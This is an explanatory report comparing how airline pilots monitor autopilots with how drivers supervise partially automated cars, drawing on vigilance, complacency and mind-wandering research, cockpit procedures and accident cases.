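# Airline autopilot monitoring compared with the supervision of driving automation

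## Two supervision jobs: the airline cockpit and the partly automated car

Supervising automation means watching a machine do a job, checking that it does the job properly, and taking over when it does not. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades. Drivers began much later, with cars that steer and control their own speed but still need someone to watch the road. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) gave 2019 as the year this equipment began to move from expensive models into ordinary ones. On paper, pilots and drivers have the same duty, but they carry it out under very different conditions.

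### What an autopilot does on an ordinary flight

An autopilot is a control system that holds whatever the pilots have set. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lists its usual tasks in a handbook for pilots as keeping an altitude, climbing or descending to a new one, turning to a heading, joining a course, and flying an approach to a runway. On most large airliners, an autothrottle also sets engine power. A computer called the flight management system supports both. It stores the route as a series of waypoints and gives the autopilot its targets.

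The crew's work with these systems starts at the gate, where the pilots load the route and check it. *On autopilot* (2019), by Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, explains that the computer needs much more than the start and destination entered into a car's satellite navigation. A pilot then takes off by hand. US rules bar the autopilot below 500 feet on take-off and initial climb, unless the FAA has approved a lower height. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the FAA's oversight of pilot training by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes the crew's options above that height. The pilots can let the aircraft follow the stored route, keep the autopilot on but set the heading, speed and altitude themselves, fly by hand with steering cues on the display, or fly by hand with no help. The audit quotes an FAA estimate that automation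 is in use for 90 percent of flight time.

The remaining tenth includes most of the time close to the ground. Many airliners can land automatically, but BALPA, the British pilots' union, says fewer than 1 percent of landings are automatic. BALPA also says that cockpit computers do only what pilots tell them to do. That describes the design fairly, but it is less accurate when something goes wrong. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, collected reports of an aircraft that turned the wrong way over a checkpoint and another that sank below the altitude at which it should have levelled off. They could not tell how much was due to faulty hardware and how much to pilots setting it up wrongly, and a crew in mid-flight has the same difficulty.

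The autopilot takes over the continuous handling and leaves the crew to choose, enter and check, but the crew remains responsible for the flight path. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's current guidance to airlines, treats one pilot as flying the aircraft at every moment, whether or not the autopilot is on, while the other monitors. Both must know where the aircraft is and where it should be, and be able to fly it there by hand. The FAA also advises airlines against policies that deal only with the use of automation, because such policies can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the equipment.

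### What a Level 2 car does, and how Level 3 differs

The common vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself everywhere). The text SAE shares with the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), divides driving into subtasks. These include steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events on the road. The last is easy to overlook because good drivers do it without effort.

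Partial driving automation, or Level 2, controls steering and speed, usually by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front. The driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible. SAE International's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states that the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands not steering. A list of duties from the standard, which Simmons Wavelength reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation*, adds that the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on and must perform the entire driving task immediately whenever the need arises. The system must disengage as soon as the driver requests it.

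The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for detecting hazards, so the car can encounter a situation it cannot handle and give no warning. Casner and Hutchins describe a car using adaptive cruise control to follow another car, which swerves and reveals a stopped vehicle ahead. The system needs time to identify what is now in front of it, and it probably will not handle the situation. The driver has to see the stopped vehicle, realise that the car is not going to brake, and brake.

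In conditional driving automation, or Level 3, the system drives by itself within set conditions, so the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Engineers call the conditions the system is designed for, such as roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. The 2021 standard from ISO and SAE gives the example of a feature that handles dense traffic on a motorway and hands back control when the jam clears. Under an earlier edition (SAE International, 2016), a Level 3 system was expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. If the person still does not respond, the 2021 edition allows for a fallback such as stopping in the lane.

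A Level 3 car detects problems and alerts the driver, whereas a Level 2 driver has to notice them unaided. An airline crew is in roughly the same position as the Level 2 driver, because although the crew have alarms to help them, they may not sit back and wait for one. The Level 2 driver is therefore the pilot's closer counterpart.

Two details of the J3016 definitions cause trouble. The level belongs to the feature in use, not to the car, so a single trip may involve several levels. The levels also describe the role that designers expect a person to play, regardless of what the person does, so a driver who ignores the road while the system steers is still, by definition, the driver. J3016 assigns duties but does not establish whether people can perform them. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme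 and found a mismatch between its terms and what those groups understand or need, though they doubted that anyone could easily write a clearly better one.

### The two jobs side by side

In the table, the time budget is the time from a warning or visible hazard to the last moment when action can still prevent harm.

| | Airline crew | Driver of a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of supervisors | Two | One |
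| Selection and training | Professional selection; training and tests on each aircraft type | Ordinary driving licence; owner's manual |
| Nearby hazards | Few at cruise, more near the ground | Many, often metres away |
| How the machine signals its limits | Mode displays and alarms; some failures are quiet | Icons and chimes; sometimes nothing |
| Typical time budget | Minutes at cruise, seconds near the ground | Seconds or less |
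| Who watches the supervisor | The other pilot | A camera or other sensor, if anything |

Some of these entries make aviation look better than it is. Airlines must train pilots on the automation in every aircraft they fly, but when the Office of Inspector General looked at 19 simulator training plans, only five specifically mentioned monitoring. Pilots also don't always have minutes to respond. Wiener and Curry report an autopilot approach in which a bend in the radio glide path made the aircraft pitch down when it was 500 feet above the ground. The pilot knew what was happening but still didn't pull up until the aircraft was very low. On another flight, a false stall warning came at about 150 knots, just as the aircraft was due to lift off from Denver. The crew had a split second to choose between stopping and flying. They chose to stop, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

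Airliners are protected partly because moments that need a fast reaction make up a small share of the flight, and because pilots usually have their hands on the controls for take-off and landing. The long hours of pure supervision fall mostly at altitude, where pilots have more time to react. By contrast, a driver using a Level 2 system on a busy road may have idle hands while other vehicles are close.

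### From the cockpit to the car

Researchers worried about how pilots supervise automation well before cars could steer themselves. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote in 1980 that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit task but whether they should. They suspected that cockpit automation had already passed its optimal level. Designers at the time usually recommended that the machine control and the human monitor, though they commonly added that humans are not very good at monitoring. Wiener and Curry accepted both statements and doubted that more automation would remove human error.

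An airline crew at high altitude may have room to recover from a lapse in attention, a margin that drivers lack. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft flew into the ground from 2,000 feet. The autopilot on a Pan American Boeing 707 over the Atlantic also disengaged without any obvious sign. The aircraft went into a steep spiral at 36,000 feet and dropped 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

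Wiener and Curry also distinguished automated control, in which the human monitors the machine, from automated monitoring, in which the machine monitors the human, as a warning system does. Either can exist without the other. A hand-driven car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane has only automated monitoring, while a Level 2 car with a camera on the driver's face has both, so the driver and the car monitor each other. Wiener and Curry thought a human was clearly better than any automatic device at spotting a crew member who had become incapacitated or was behaving strangely. They made that judgement in 1980, and cameras have improved since, but it bears on what a car loses when it has no second supervisor.

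Three years later, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) set out the argument that most later writers start from. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These include the hardest job, stepping in when the automation fails. Meanwhile, the automation has taken away the daily practice that made the operator good at the work.

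Bainbridge describes how operators lose physical skill when they no longer control a process by hand, particularly the sense of when and how strongly to act. A once expert operator may overcorrect and then be unable to tell a fault in the plant from his own clumsiness. Knowledge also fades if nobody uses it. Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but someone who takes over in a hurry must act without it. Since a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual then.

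She sees similar problems with monitoring, citing vigilance research that found people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Plant owners also ask the operator to check an automatic controller that they installed because it does the job better than the operator. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they rarely need a human and so their operators get little practice on the job.

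Bainbridge's recommendations are quoted less often, but they may be more important for cars. She advised that a system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap, which an aircraft in the air cannot do. If a failure develops slowly enough, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a good simulator. Failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her example of such a fast process was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. A car closing on a stopped vehicle at motorway speed seems to belong with the reactor. Unlike an aircraft, the car can stop, although stopping in a live traffic lane is also dangerous.

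In 2016 Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and the design researcher Donald Norman applied this line of thought to cars in an article for the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*. Norman (2016) summarised the case on his own website, in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*. Partial automation lulls drivers into a false sense of security, and people are bad at staying alert when their help isn't needed. Drivers' help is rarely needed, given that the US had about one road death per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014. Norman estimated that a driver takes ten seconds or more to notice an anomaly and understand it, and in ten seconds a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 900 feet. Highly trained pilots can take minutes to do the same, but at cruising altitude they have that much time.

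The ten seconds include the time a driver needs to understand what has happened, so they are not a reaction time. A driver may well brake before understanding, so the size of the gap depends on what one measures. The contrast with the pilot would hold even if the figure were wrong by a fairly large amount. The article did contain one plain mistake, the claim that crew and automation fought for control of an Airbus A320 before it crashed at a 1988 air show. John Lauber, a former member of the US accident investigation board, pointed out that, according to the accident report, the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. Norman published the correction and said, reasonably, that the argument did not rest on the example.

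By 2019 Casner and Hutchins were more hopeful, at least about training. They noted that the US airline crash rate stayed level between 1983 and 1996 while advanced autopilots spread to about half of the fleet. The rate fell to near zero in later years, after airlines began to teach pilots how automation works, how it affects their own attention, and how to work as a crew. Casner and Hutchins credit this training and want drivers to receive some of it. They may be right, but the timing alone cannot prove it. Pilots were trained for a cockpit that already had a second pilot, set procedures, regular tests and, for most of the flight, several miles of altitude, none of which drivers would have. Which parts of aviation's arrangement make flying safer, and which of them can exist in a car?

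## Why attention drifts when the automation works

Pilots and drivers both find it hard to keep watching a machine that works, though a second pilot, checklists and training partly make up for this weakness. Psychologists have studied three forms of it. In the vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. In automation complacency, they check an automated system less than its real failure risk warrants because it has worked well so far. In mind wandering, their thoughts move to something unrelated to the task. The three overlap, and some researchers suspect that mind wandering explains much of the vigilance decrement, but each has its own triggers.

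### The vigilance decrement

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a simple substitute for the radar screen, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, but skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Volunteers had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. After 30 minutes, operators had lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency. In response, the air force sharply shortened their shifts.

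Most early researchers measured the decrement as a rise in missed signals over time, and a few also timed the responses. One experiment described in *The vigilance decrement* found that responses slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and that an interruption after 40 minutes helped. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on drivers, reports that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. Long watches, undemanding tasks and rare signals make a decline more likely.

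Researchers disagree about why attention drifts. Many believe that monitoring is hard work that drains mental resources faster than people can replenish them, in which case rest should restore performance. Others think that people learn how seldom they are needed and shift their attention to something more rewarding. If so, even a rested supervisor would give the machine only as much attention as it seemed to need.

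Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do but watch. Pilots also answer the radio and read checklists, and drivers still have a route to follow, so the decline in detection he measured may not apply well to either job.

### Automation complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

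An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the routine caught 14 at high reliability and nine at low reliability. For half of the participants, reliability stayed either high or low throughout, and for the other half it switched between the two every ten minutes. When the routine missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a gauge had moved off centre and press a key. The researchers had warned everyone that the routine was imperfect, but told them to focus on the other two tasks.

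The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught more of the malfunctions that the automation missed, and after the fourth block it was catching more than 80 percent. Detection stayed low in the group whose automation had constant reliability. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

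When the routine's reliability stayed constant, whether it caught 14 malfunctions in 16 or only nine made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. The constancy itself seems to have impaired their monitoring. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people form an early judgement of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. Someone whose car has steered well on every commute has had much the same experience. However, the laboratory routine failed at least twice every ten minutes, which would be far too often for any product on sale.

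Competing work also contributed. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was monitoring the system detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise ties complacency to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention. A Level 2 system reduces the driver's manual work, so the competition is more likely to come from a phone or a passenger.

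### How a more reliable system can be supervised worse

Failures are also harder to spot because they are rare. In a laboratory test, people briefly viewed road scenes, 1 percent of which contained hazards, and missed 57 percent of the hazards. Their brief view is closer to that of someone who glances up from a screen. A driver who watches the road continuously has much longer to look, so the result does not estimate how many hazards that driver would miss.

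If people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer, more reliable automation can leave more failures uncaught. All the numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented system | Failures per 1,000 hours | Chance that the supervisor catches a failure in time | Undetected failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 95% | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
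| C | 0.4 | 20% | 0.32 |

The last column is the number of failures multiplied by the chance of missing each one. For system B, that is 4 × 0.40 = 1.6. B fails one-fifth as often as A but leaves 60 percent more failures undetected. To match A's total, B's supervisor would have to catch 75 percent of B's failures.

System C has the least attentive supervisor but the fewest undetected failures. Even if that person caught nothing, C would produce only 0.4 undetected failures per 1,000 hours, fewer than System A with an excellent supervisor. Greater reliability can therefore reduce undetected failures even when it makes supervisors less attentive. The problem is with systems that work well enough for people to stop watching but still fail often enough to need supervision.

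How steeply detection actually falls is uncertain. The drop from 95 to 60 percent is an assumption. The 1992 experiment found no such drop between its two levels of constant reliability, although both levels were very low for automation in a car or an aircraft.

### What pilots think about while the autopilot flies

In *Thoughts in flight* (2014), Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, another aspect of the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated (such as dinner).

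Pilots chose whether to let the computer manage the descent or to plan it themselves and set each altitude. When the computer managed it, 56 percent of their answers were about wider aspects of the flight, compared with 29 percent when they planned it themselves. Designers promise that automation will free pilots to think ahead in this way. The share of unrelated thoughts hardly differed, at 18 and 21 percent.

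Unrelated thoughts depended more on how the flight was going. Pilots who were on course to meet the altitude and speed targets reported them 21 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those who were about to miss one. The figure was 2 percent (one answer out of 43) when either pilot was operating the automation's controls, and 25 percent when neither was. Pilots in difficulty are usually also busier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of success from the effect of having little to do. The figures are probably higher on long flights, since these pilots had a short, demanding task and knew that researchers were evaluating them.

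Unrelated thoughts do no harm if nothing happens in the meantime, so Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured what pilots missed. They gave 16 pilots the role of pilot monitoring while another pilot acted as pilot flying. The pilot monitoring had to make altitude callouts, which are set phrases said aloud as the aircraft descends to each assigned altitude.

These pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine. A pilot working with the researchers sat in the other seat and followed requests but volunteered no help. The result therefore shows how often a professional pilot misses callouts without a colleague's support. A missed callout does not mean that the aircraft missed its altitude.

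Performance did not decline significantly from the first callout to the third. The flight segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, but in the laboratory most of the vigilance decrement appears within that time. Casner and Schooler attribute the result to frequent interruptions, since the pilots could seldom watch for more than a few minutes before they had to talk to controllers or the other pilot, or operate equipment.

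The interruptions also caused missed callouts. Pilots made 82 percent of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42 percent when they were doing something else as the callout came due. Their minds wandered more when they had no other tasks. They reported unrelated thoughts in 43 percent of checks then, compared with about 10 percent when they were busy. Distraction, mind wandering or both accompanied 23 of the 35 missed callouts, and the other 12 remained unexplained.

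The same pilots also took a turn as pilot flying. With the highest level of automation on, pilots in both roles mostly watched it, and they spent similar amounts of time operating equipment or talking. Yet their thoughts were unrelated to the flight in 41 percent of checks when they were monitoring and in 21 percent when they were the pilot flying. Being in charge of the aircraft seems to hold attention even when the autopilot is on. A Level 2 driver is formally in charge and has nobody else to rely on, so may be more like the pilot flying, but that would help only if drivers still felt that they were driving.

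Mind wandering may also weaken pilots' skills over time. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) linked it to weaker performance on the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

### What happens to drivers

A driver supervising partial automation on a quiet motorway must watch for long periods, with little to do and only rare signals to detect. *Underload on the Road*, a review of 20 papers, cites an analysis which found that a partly automated car on real roads needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. Only two of the 20 papers report on-road experiments, and the review groups Levels 1 to 3 together. In several of the experiments, drivers felt less engaged after an automated drive than before it. In one, engagement fell further among drivers who used automation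 than among those who did not, and in another, drivers reported more mind wandering after automated driving than after manual driving.

The review excluded experiments in which drivers did something else at the same time, to focus on people using the equipment as intended, but many drivers on the road do not use it that way. The review cites evidence that drivers are more likely to use a smartphone or take up other activities when the car is partly driving itself. Car makers try to counter this with attention warnings, but a camera can detect a driver looking at a phone more easily than one who is facing the road and thinking about work.

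Researchers can look for this less visible kind of inattention in brain recordings. In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people in a prototype car on a test track, in manual driving and at Levels 2 and 3. In each mode, the researchers played sounds the drivers did not have to respond to and measured the brain's electrical reaction to unexpected ones. The reaction was strongest in manual driving, which suggests drivers took in less of their surroundings when the car was driving. Yet the drivers rated Level 2 as no less demanding than manual driving.

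A driver may therefore feel fully occupied while noticing less. The evidence is not settled, since some earlier experiments found a stronger reaction to sounds in automated driving than in manual driving. Figalová and colleagues also could not tell whether their drivers had withdrawn their attention or used it up supervising the car.

More recent work has not overturned this picture. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) describes it as widely accepted that driving automation reduces situation awareness and increases drowsiness, distraction and other activities at the wheel. It also cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving, which agrees with the test-track ratings.

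Their own experiment tested when drivers choose to use automation. Twenty-nine people made six simulator drives of about eight minutes each and could switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked. They used it less in more complex traffic. In half of the drives they also had to do sums aloud, but this distraction had no significant effect on how much they used the system. Leaving it off in difficult traffic is sensible, but it means that drivers use it mostly in simpler traffic, where there is less to keep them alert. The system controlled only speed, so the drivers still had to steer. A Level 2 car would have given them even less to do.

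### Keeping the supervisor busy

If attention drifts because the supervisor has too little to do, designers and airlines could add tasks. In a cockpit, that means more manual flying. This would probably hold the attention of the pilot at the controls, but it adds workload and more chances for error. It also seems to do little for the other pilot. Casner and Schooler compared flights that a colleague flew by hand with flights on the highest level of automation, and found no significant difference in how often the monitoring pilot's mind wandered. Giving the monitoring pilot extra tasks interferes with monitoring, as with the callouts, where success fell by about half when the pilot was busy.

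People could instead take turns with the machine. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 adults alternate ten-minute periods of manual and automated control. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, and people lose that gain when they take the task back. But the gain shrank with practice, and returning to manual control caused no lasting drop in performance. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that handing control back to people from time to time can prevent complacency. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, an undated set of NASA slides, lists the broader idea of using less automation to keep pilots' workload up as never explored.

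Conversation is a simple way for pilots to stay aware of their position, but a driver alone in a car has nobody to talk to. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler mention an earlier experiment by Casner in which even perfunctory talk between pilots about where they were and where they were going was enough to restore the awareness that navigation equipment had seemingly taken away.

For cars, the closest equivalent to manual flying is shared steering, in which the driver and the automation both turn the wheel. The driver feels the automation's force and continually corrects it. The alternative is traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a driving simulator with 24 people aged 23 to 36. The car travelled at 50 kilometres an hour along a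 two-way rural road and repeatedly overtook slower traffic. Once in every automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider.

Drivers reacted faster with shared steering, by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large difference. They also kept a longer time to collision and needed less force at the wheel. But the researchers identified the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, so part of the gap in reaction time may come from the measurement. The experiment shows that a driver who is already steering can correct an error quickly. Because the drivers knew that the automation might cause a collision, and each drive lasted less than two minutes, it does not establish whether shared steering would keep drivers attentive for an hour.

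Shared steering also has drawbacks. Some drivers complained that the system resisted their input or aimed for a different path. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, so drivers may not prefer the arrangement in which they react fastest. Drivers who have to steer all the time also get much less relief from the automation, and that relief is presumably why many people buy it.

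### What professional training changes

Training does not remove the drift. Pilots with thousands of hours of experience missed a quarter of their callouts even with an experimenter sitting behind them. Experience may even bring the drift on sooner. The pilots' minds wandered as much at the start of a flight segment as later on, and Casner and Schooler suggest that people who already know how rarely they are needed have no reason to wait before letting their minds wander. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts as well as beginners become complacent, and that practice alone does not overcome it.

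Sharpe (2025) goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, arguing that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. That may be true, but a supervisor whose attention is far from perfect can still be useful. *Mission Impossible*, a UC Santa Barbara news item about the callout experiment, concludes that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, however carefully they are selected or trained. The experiment could not establish that, because every participant was a professional pilot and there was no untrained comparison group. The pilots may also have had little training in monitoring. According to the NASA slides, airlines do little of it, which is consistent with the US audit's findings on simulator training plans.

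Casner and Schooler left open whether people can learn to control when their minds wander, but their data give some reason to think that pilots do. On the approach to an airport, controllers assign altitudes one at a time, with gaps in between. The pilots had 32 of their 38 unrelated thoughts during those gaps, and their callouts did not get worse. During the earlier descent, pilots' minds wandered even though one altitude followed another with few breaks. They made 68 percent of the callouts due just before they reported unrelated thoughts, compared with 91 percent of those due before they reported thoughts about the flight. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not ask whether the pilots had chosen when to let their minds wander.

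Professional experience therefore seems to limit the harm from drifting attention, at least when the work has predictable pauses. A pilot knows which altitude comes next and roughly when the aircraft will reach it. A driver could learn the same habit, but can't predict when the next stopped car will appear.

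## Two pilots, set roles, callouts and checklists

Airlines divide the work between two pilots and give them procedures to follow because they do not expect either to stay alert unaided. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot, and the pilot monitoring checks it. Set phrases, checklists and rules about conversation prompt both pilots to look at specific things at specific times.

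### One change of altitude

Suppose an airliner is level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot on, and a controller clears it to climb to 13,000. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by a working group from airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, recommends a procedure for this because missed altitudes are among the most common errors in flight. The table combines that procedure with the guide's division of work for a heading change, which follows the same pattern. Airlines differ in the details.

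| Stage | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Listens to the radio, then confirms the new altitude with the other pilot | Reads the clearance back to the controller, then confirms it with the other pilot |
| Setting | Dials 13,000 into the altitude window and points to it | Points to the same window and confirms the figure |
| Mode | Selects a climb mode, points to it on the mode display and says its name | Reads the mode display and checks that the mode is right |
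| Climb | Watches the flight instruments | Watches the flight instruments |
| 12,000 feet | Calls "1,000 to go" and names the mode that should appear at level-off | Calls out the altitude passing and the altitude assigned |
| 13,000 feet | Calls "ALT HOLD" when the display shows that mode | Checks that the aircraft has levelled off |

If the pilot flying is steering by hand, the pilot monitoring turns the knobs and selects the modes instead.

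The mode display, or flight mode annunciator, shows the crew which of several methods the autopilot is using. Even when the crew has set the right altitude, the autopilot may reach it in the wrong way. In 2013 an Airbus A321 crew described such a case to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' accounts of their own mistakes. The aircraft was descending along a route with altitude limits at several points. After the captain adjusted the descent and re-engaged the automatic profile, the autopilot switched to a mode that holds a rate of descent. Both pilots were busy with a discussion and missed the change. They crossed one point at 14,000 feet when they should have been between 15,000 and 16,000.

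The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) advises airlines to specify in advance what size of deviation requires a callout, what the pilot monitoring should say, and when to take over. In its example, an aircraft on approach is slightly above the glide path. The pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the path. If two successive challenges bring no response and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around", takes the controls and abandons the landing.

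Because a callout requires an answer, it checks the pilot as well as the aircraft. A pilot who is ill or fixated on another problem may look normal from the next seat, but after two unanswered challenges, the other pilot has a reason to act without first working out what is wrong.

### Why "pilot not flying" became "pilot monitoring"

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), an earlier circular on cockpit procedures, said this term "misses the point", because accident data, studies of crews and pilots' experience all pointed to that pilot's vital role as a monitor. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the old name sounded passive because it described only what the pilot was not doing.

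The new name is also flawed because it suggests that the pilot flying need not monitor, although the altitude change requires both pilots to check the same display and instruments. The working group considered alternatives such as "pilot A" and "pilot B" but found none that was clearly better. It also quoted one major airline's definitions of the two roles, neither of which mentioned monitoring the flight path as a primary responsibility. The group proposed making monitoring the flight path the pilot monitoring's first duty, ahead of radio calls and aircraft systems.

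The 2017 circular, which the FAA lists as active, makes the pilot flying responsible for managing the flight path and the pilot monitoring responsible for watching it at all times. Both must consider where the aircraft is and where it is going, and whether it has the right speed and height. The pilot flying should hand over control before starting anything distracting, with one pilot assigning the role aloud and the other accepting it. The pilot monitoring should speak up about potential deviations as well as actual ones.

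The circular is advisory, but a 2013 US rule requires airline crews to follow their company's monitoring procedures and airlines to include monitoring in their training. Training matters because the circular's advice on how to watch is harder to follow than its advice on what to say. One suggestion is to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot or the other pilot flies it. The FAA cites no test of this technique, but it is consistent with Casner and Schooler's finding that pilots' minds wandered about half as often when they were the pilot flying.

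### Watching hardest where errors leave least time

Nobody can watch with full attention for a whole flight, so the Flight Safety Foundation advises crews to ration their attention. Its guide divides a flight into areas of low, medium and high vulnerability, according to how likely a deviation is, how serious it would be, and how long the crew would have to correct it.

Steady cruise above 10,000 feet is a low area. Either pilot may do other work, but not both at once, and they can eat or chat as long as one keeps watching the flight path. Climbs and descents are generally medium areas, where the pilot monitoring may do short, essential jobs such as entering a new route. High areas include the final approach, any turn or change of speed, and the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. In high areas, both pilots should put off everything that does not concern the flight path, even important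 work. On a short, low flight, nearly the whole trip may be a high area.

Under the guide's standard, pilots should scan the instruments as often as they would if they were flying the same manoeuvre by hand. The guide gives no specific figure. By this standard, a turn flown on autopilot needs as much monitoring as one flown by hand, even though it takes less work.

Planning the workload is meant to keep other tasks from distracting crews from monitoring. The guide cites a NASA review of 107 incident reports in which crews had neglected one task while attending to another. In 69 percent of cases, the neglected task was monitoring the aircraft's status or position, or the actions of the pilot at the controls. A badly designed procedure can cause the same problem. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when crews often receive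 new altitudes and radio frequencies. The airline dropped the announcement because it took one pilot's attention off the flight path when both pilots were needed.

A crew that relaxes in a low area must also notice when it ends. One crew, cruising at 33,000 feet, became absorbed in a lavatory water leak. The first officer, who was flying, looked up the problem in a manual and discussed it with the captain and the cabin crew. The pilots missed a 60-degree left turn and ended up 15 to 20 nautical miles off course.

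### Two ways to use a checklist

Pilots use checklists in two ways. In the read-and-do method, a pilot reads an item, carries it out and moves to the next. This suits unfamiliar faults, which pilots shouldn't handle from memory. In the do-and-verify method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, moving across the panels in a practised order called a flow. They then use a shorter checklist to confirm the most critical items. The FAA describes this as the usual method for normal procedures.

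Do-and-verify gives the crew two chances to get each listed item right, but a pilot who skips the flow and sets the switches while reading the list has only one.

In a two-pilot cockpit, one pilot usually reads out a checklist item as a challenge, and the other looks at the control and replies with its state. The FAA prefers a reply that gives the actual setting, because a pilot can say "set" or "checked" without noticing what the setting is. It also recommends starting each checklist at a definite event, such as reaching a point 2,000 feet before the line where the aircraft must stop for the runway. Crews are more likely to forget a checklist they can do at any time during taxi. If an interruption leaves them unsure of their place, they should repeat that part of the checklist from the beginning.

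These precautions can all fail on the same item. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, describe the 2005 crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressurisation system in its manual setting. The pilots missed this during their preflight procedure, on the checklist before starting the engines and on the checklist after take-off. They then mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm and kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died.

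*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article about their research, describes how little a pilot can look before answering a checklist item. A captain glances across an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors, and everything seems to be in its usual place. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the captain looks at one selector and replies "Set". The answer may be true of that selector, but the first officer learns nothing from it about the other controls.

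*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight, and the associated checklist did not catch the omission.

### The sterile cockpit and crew resource management

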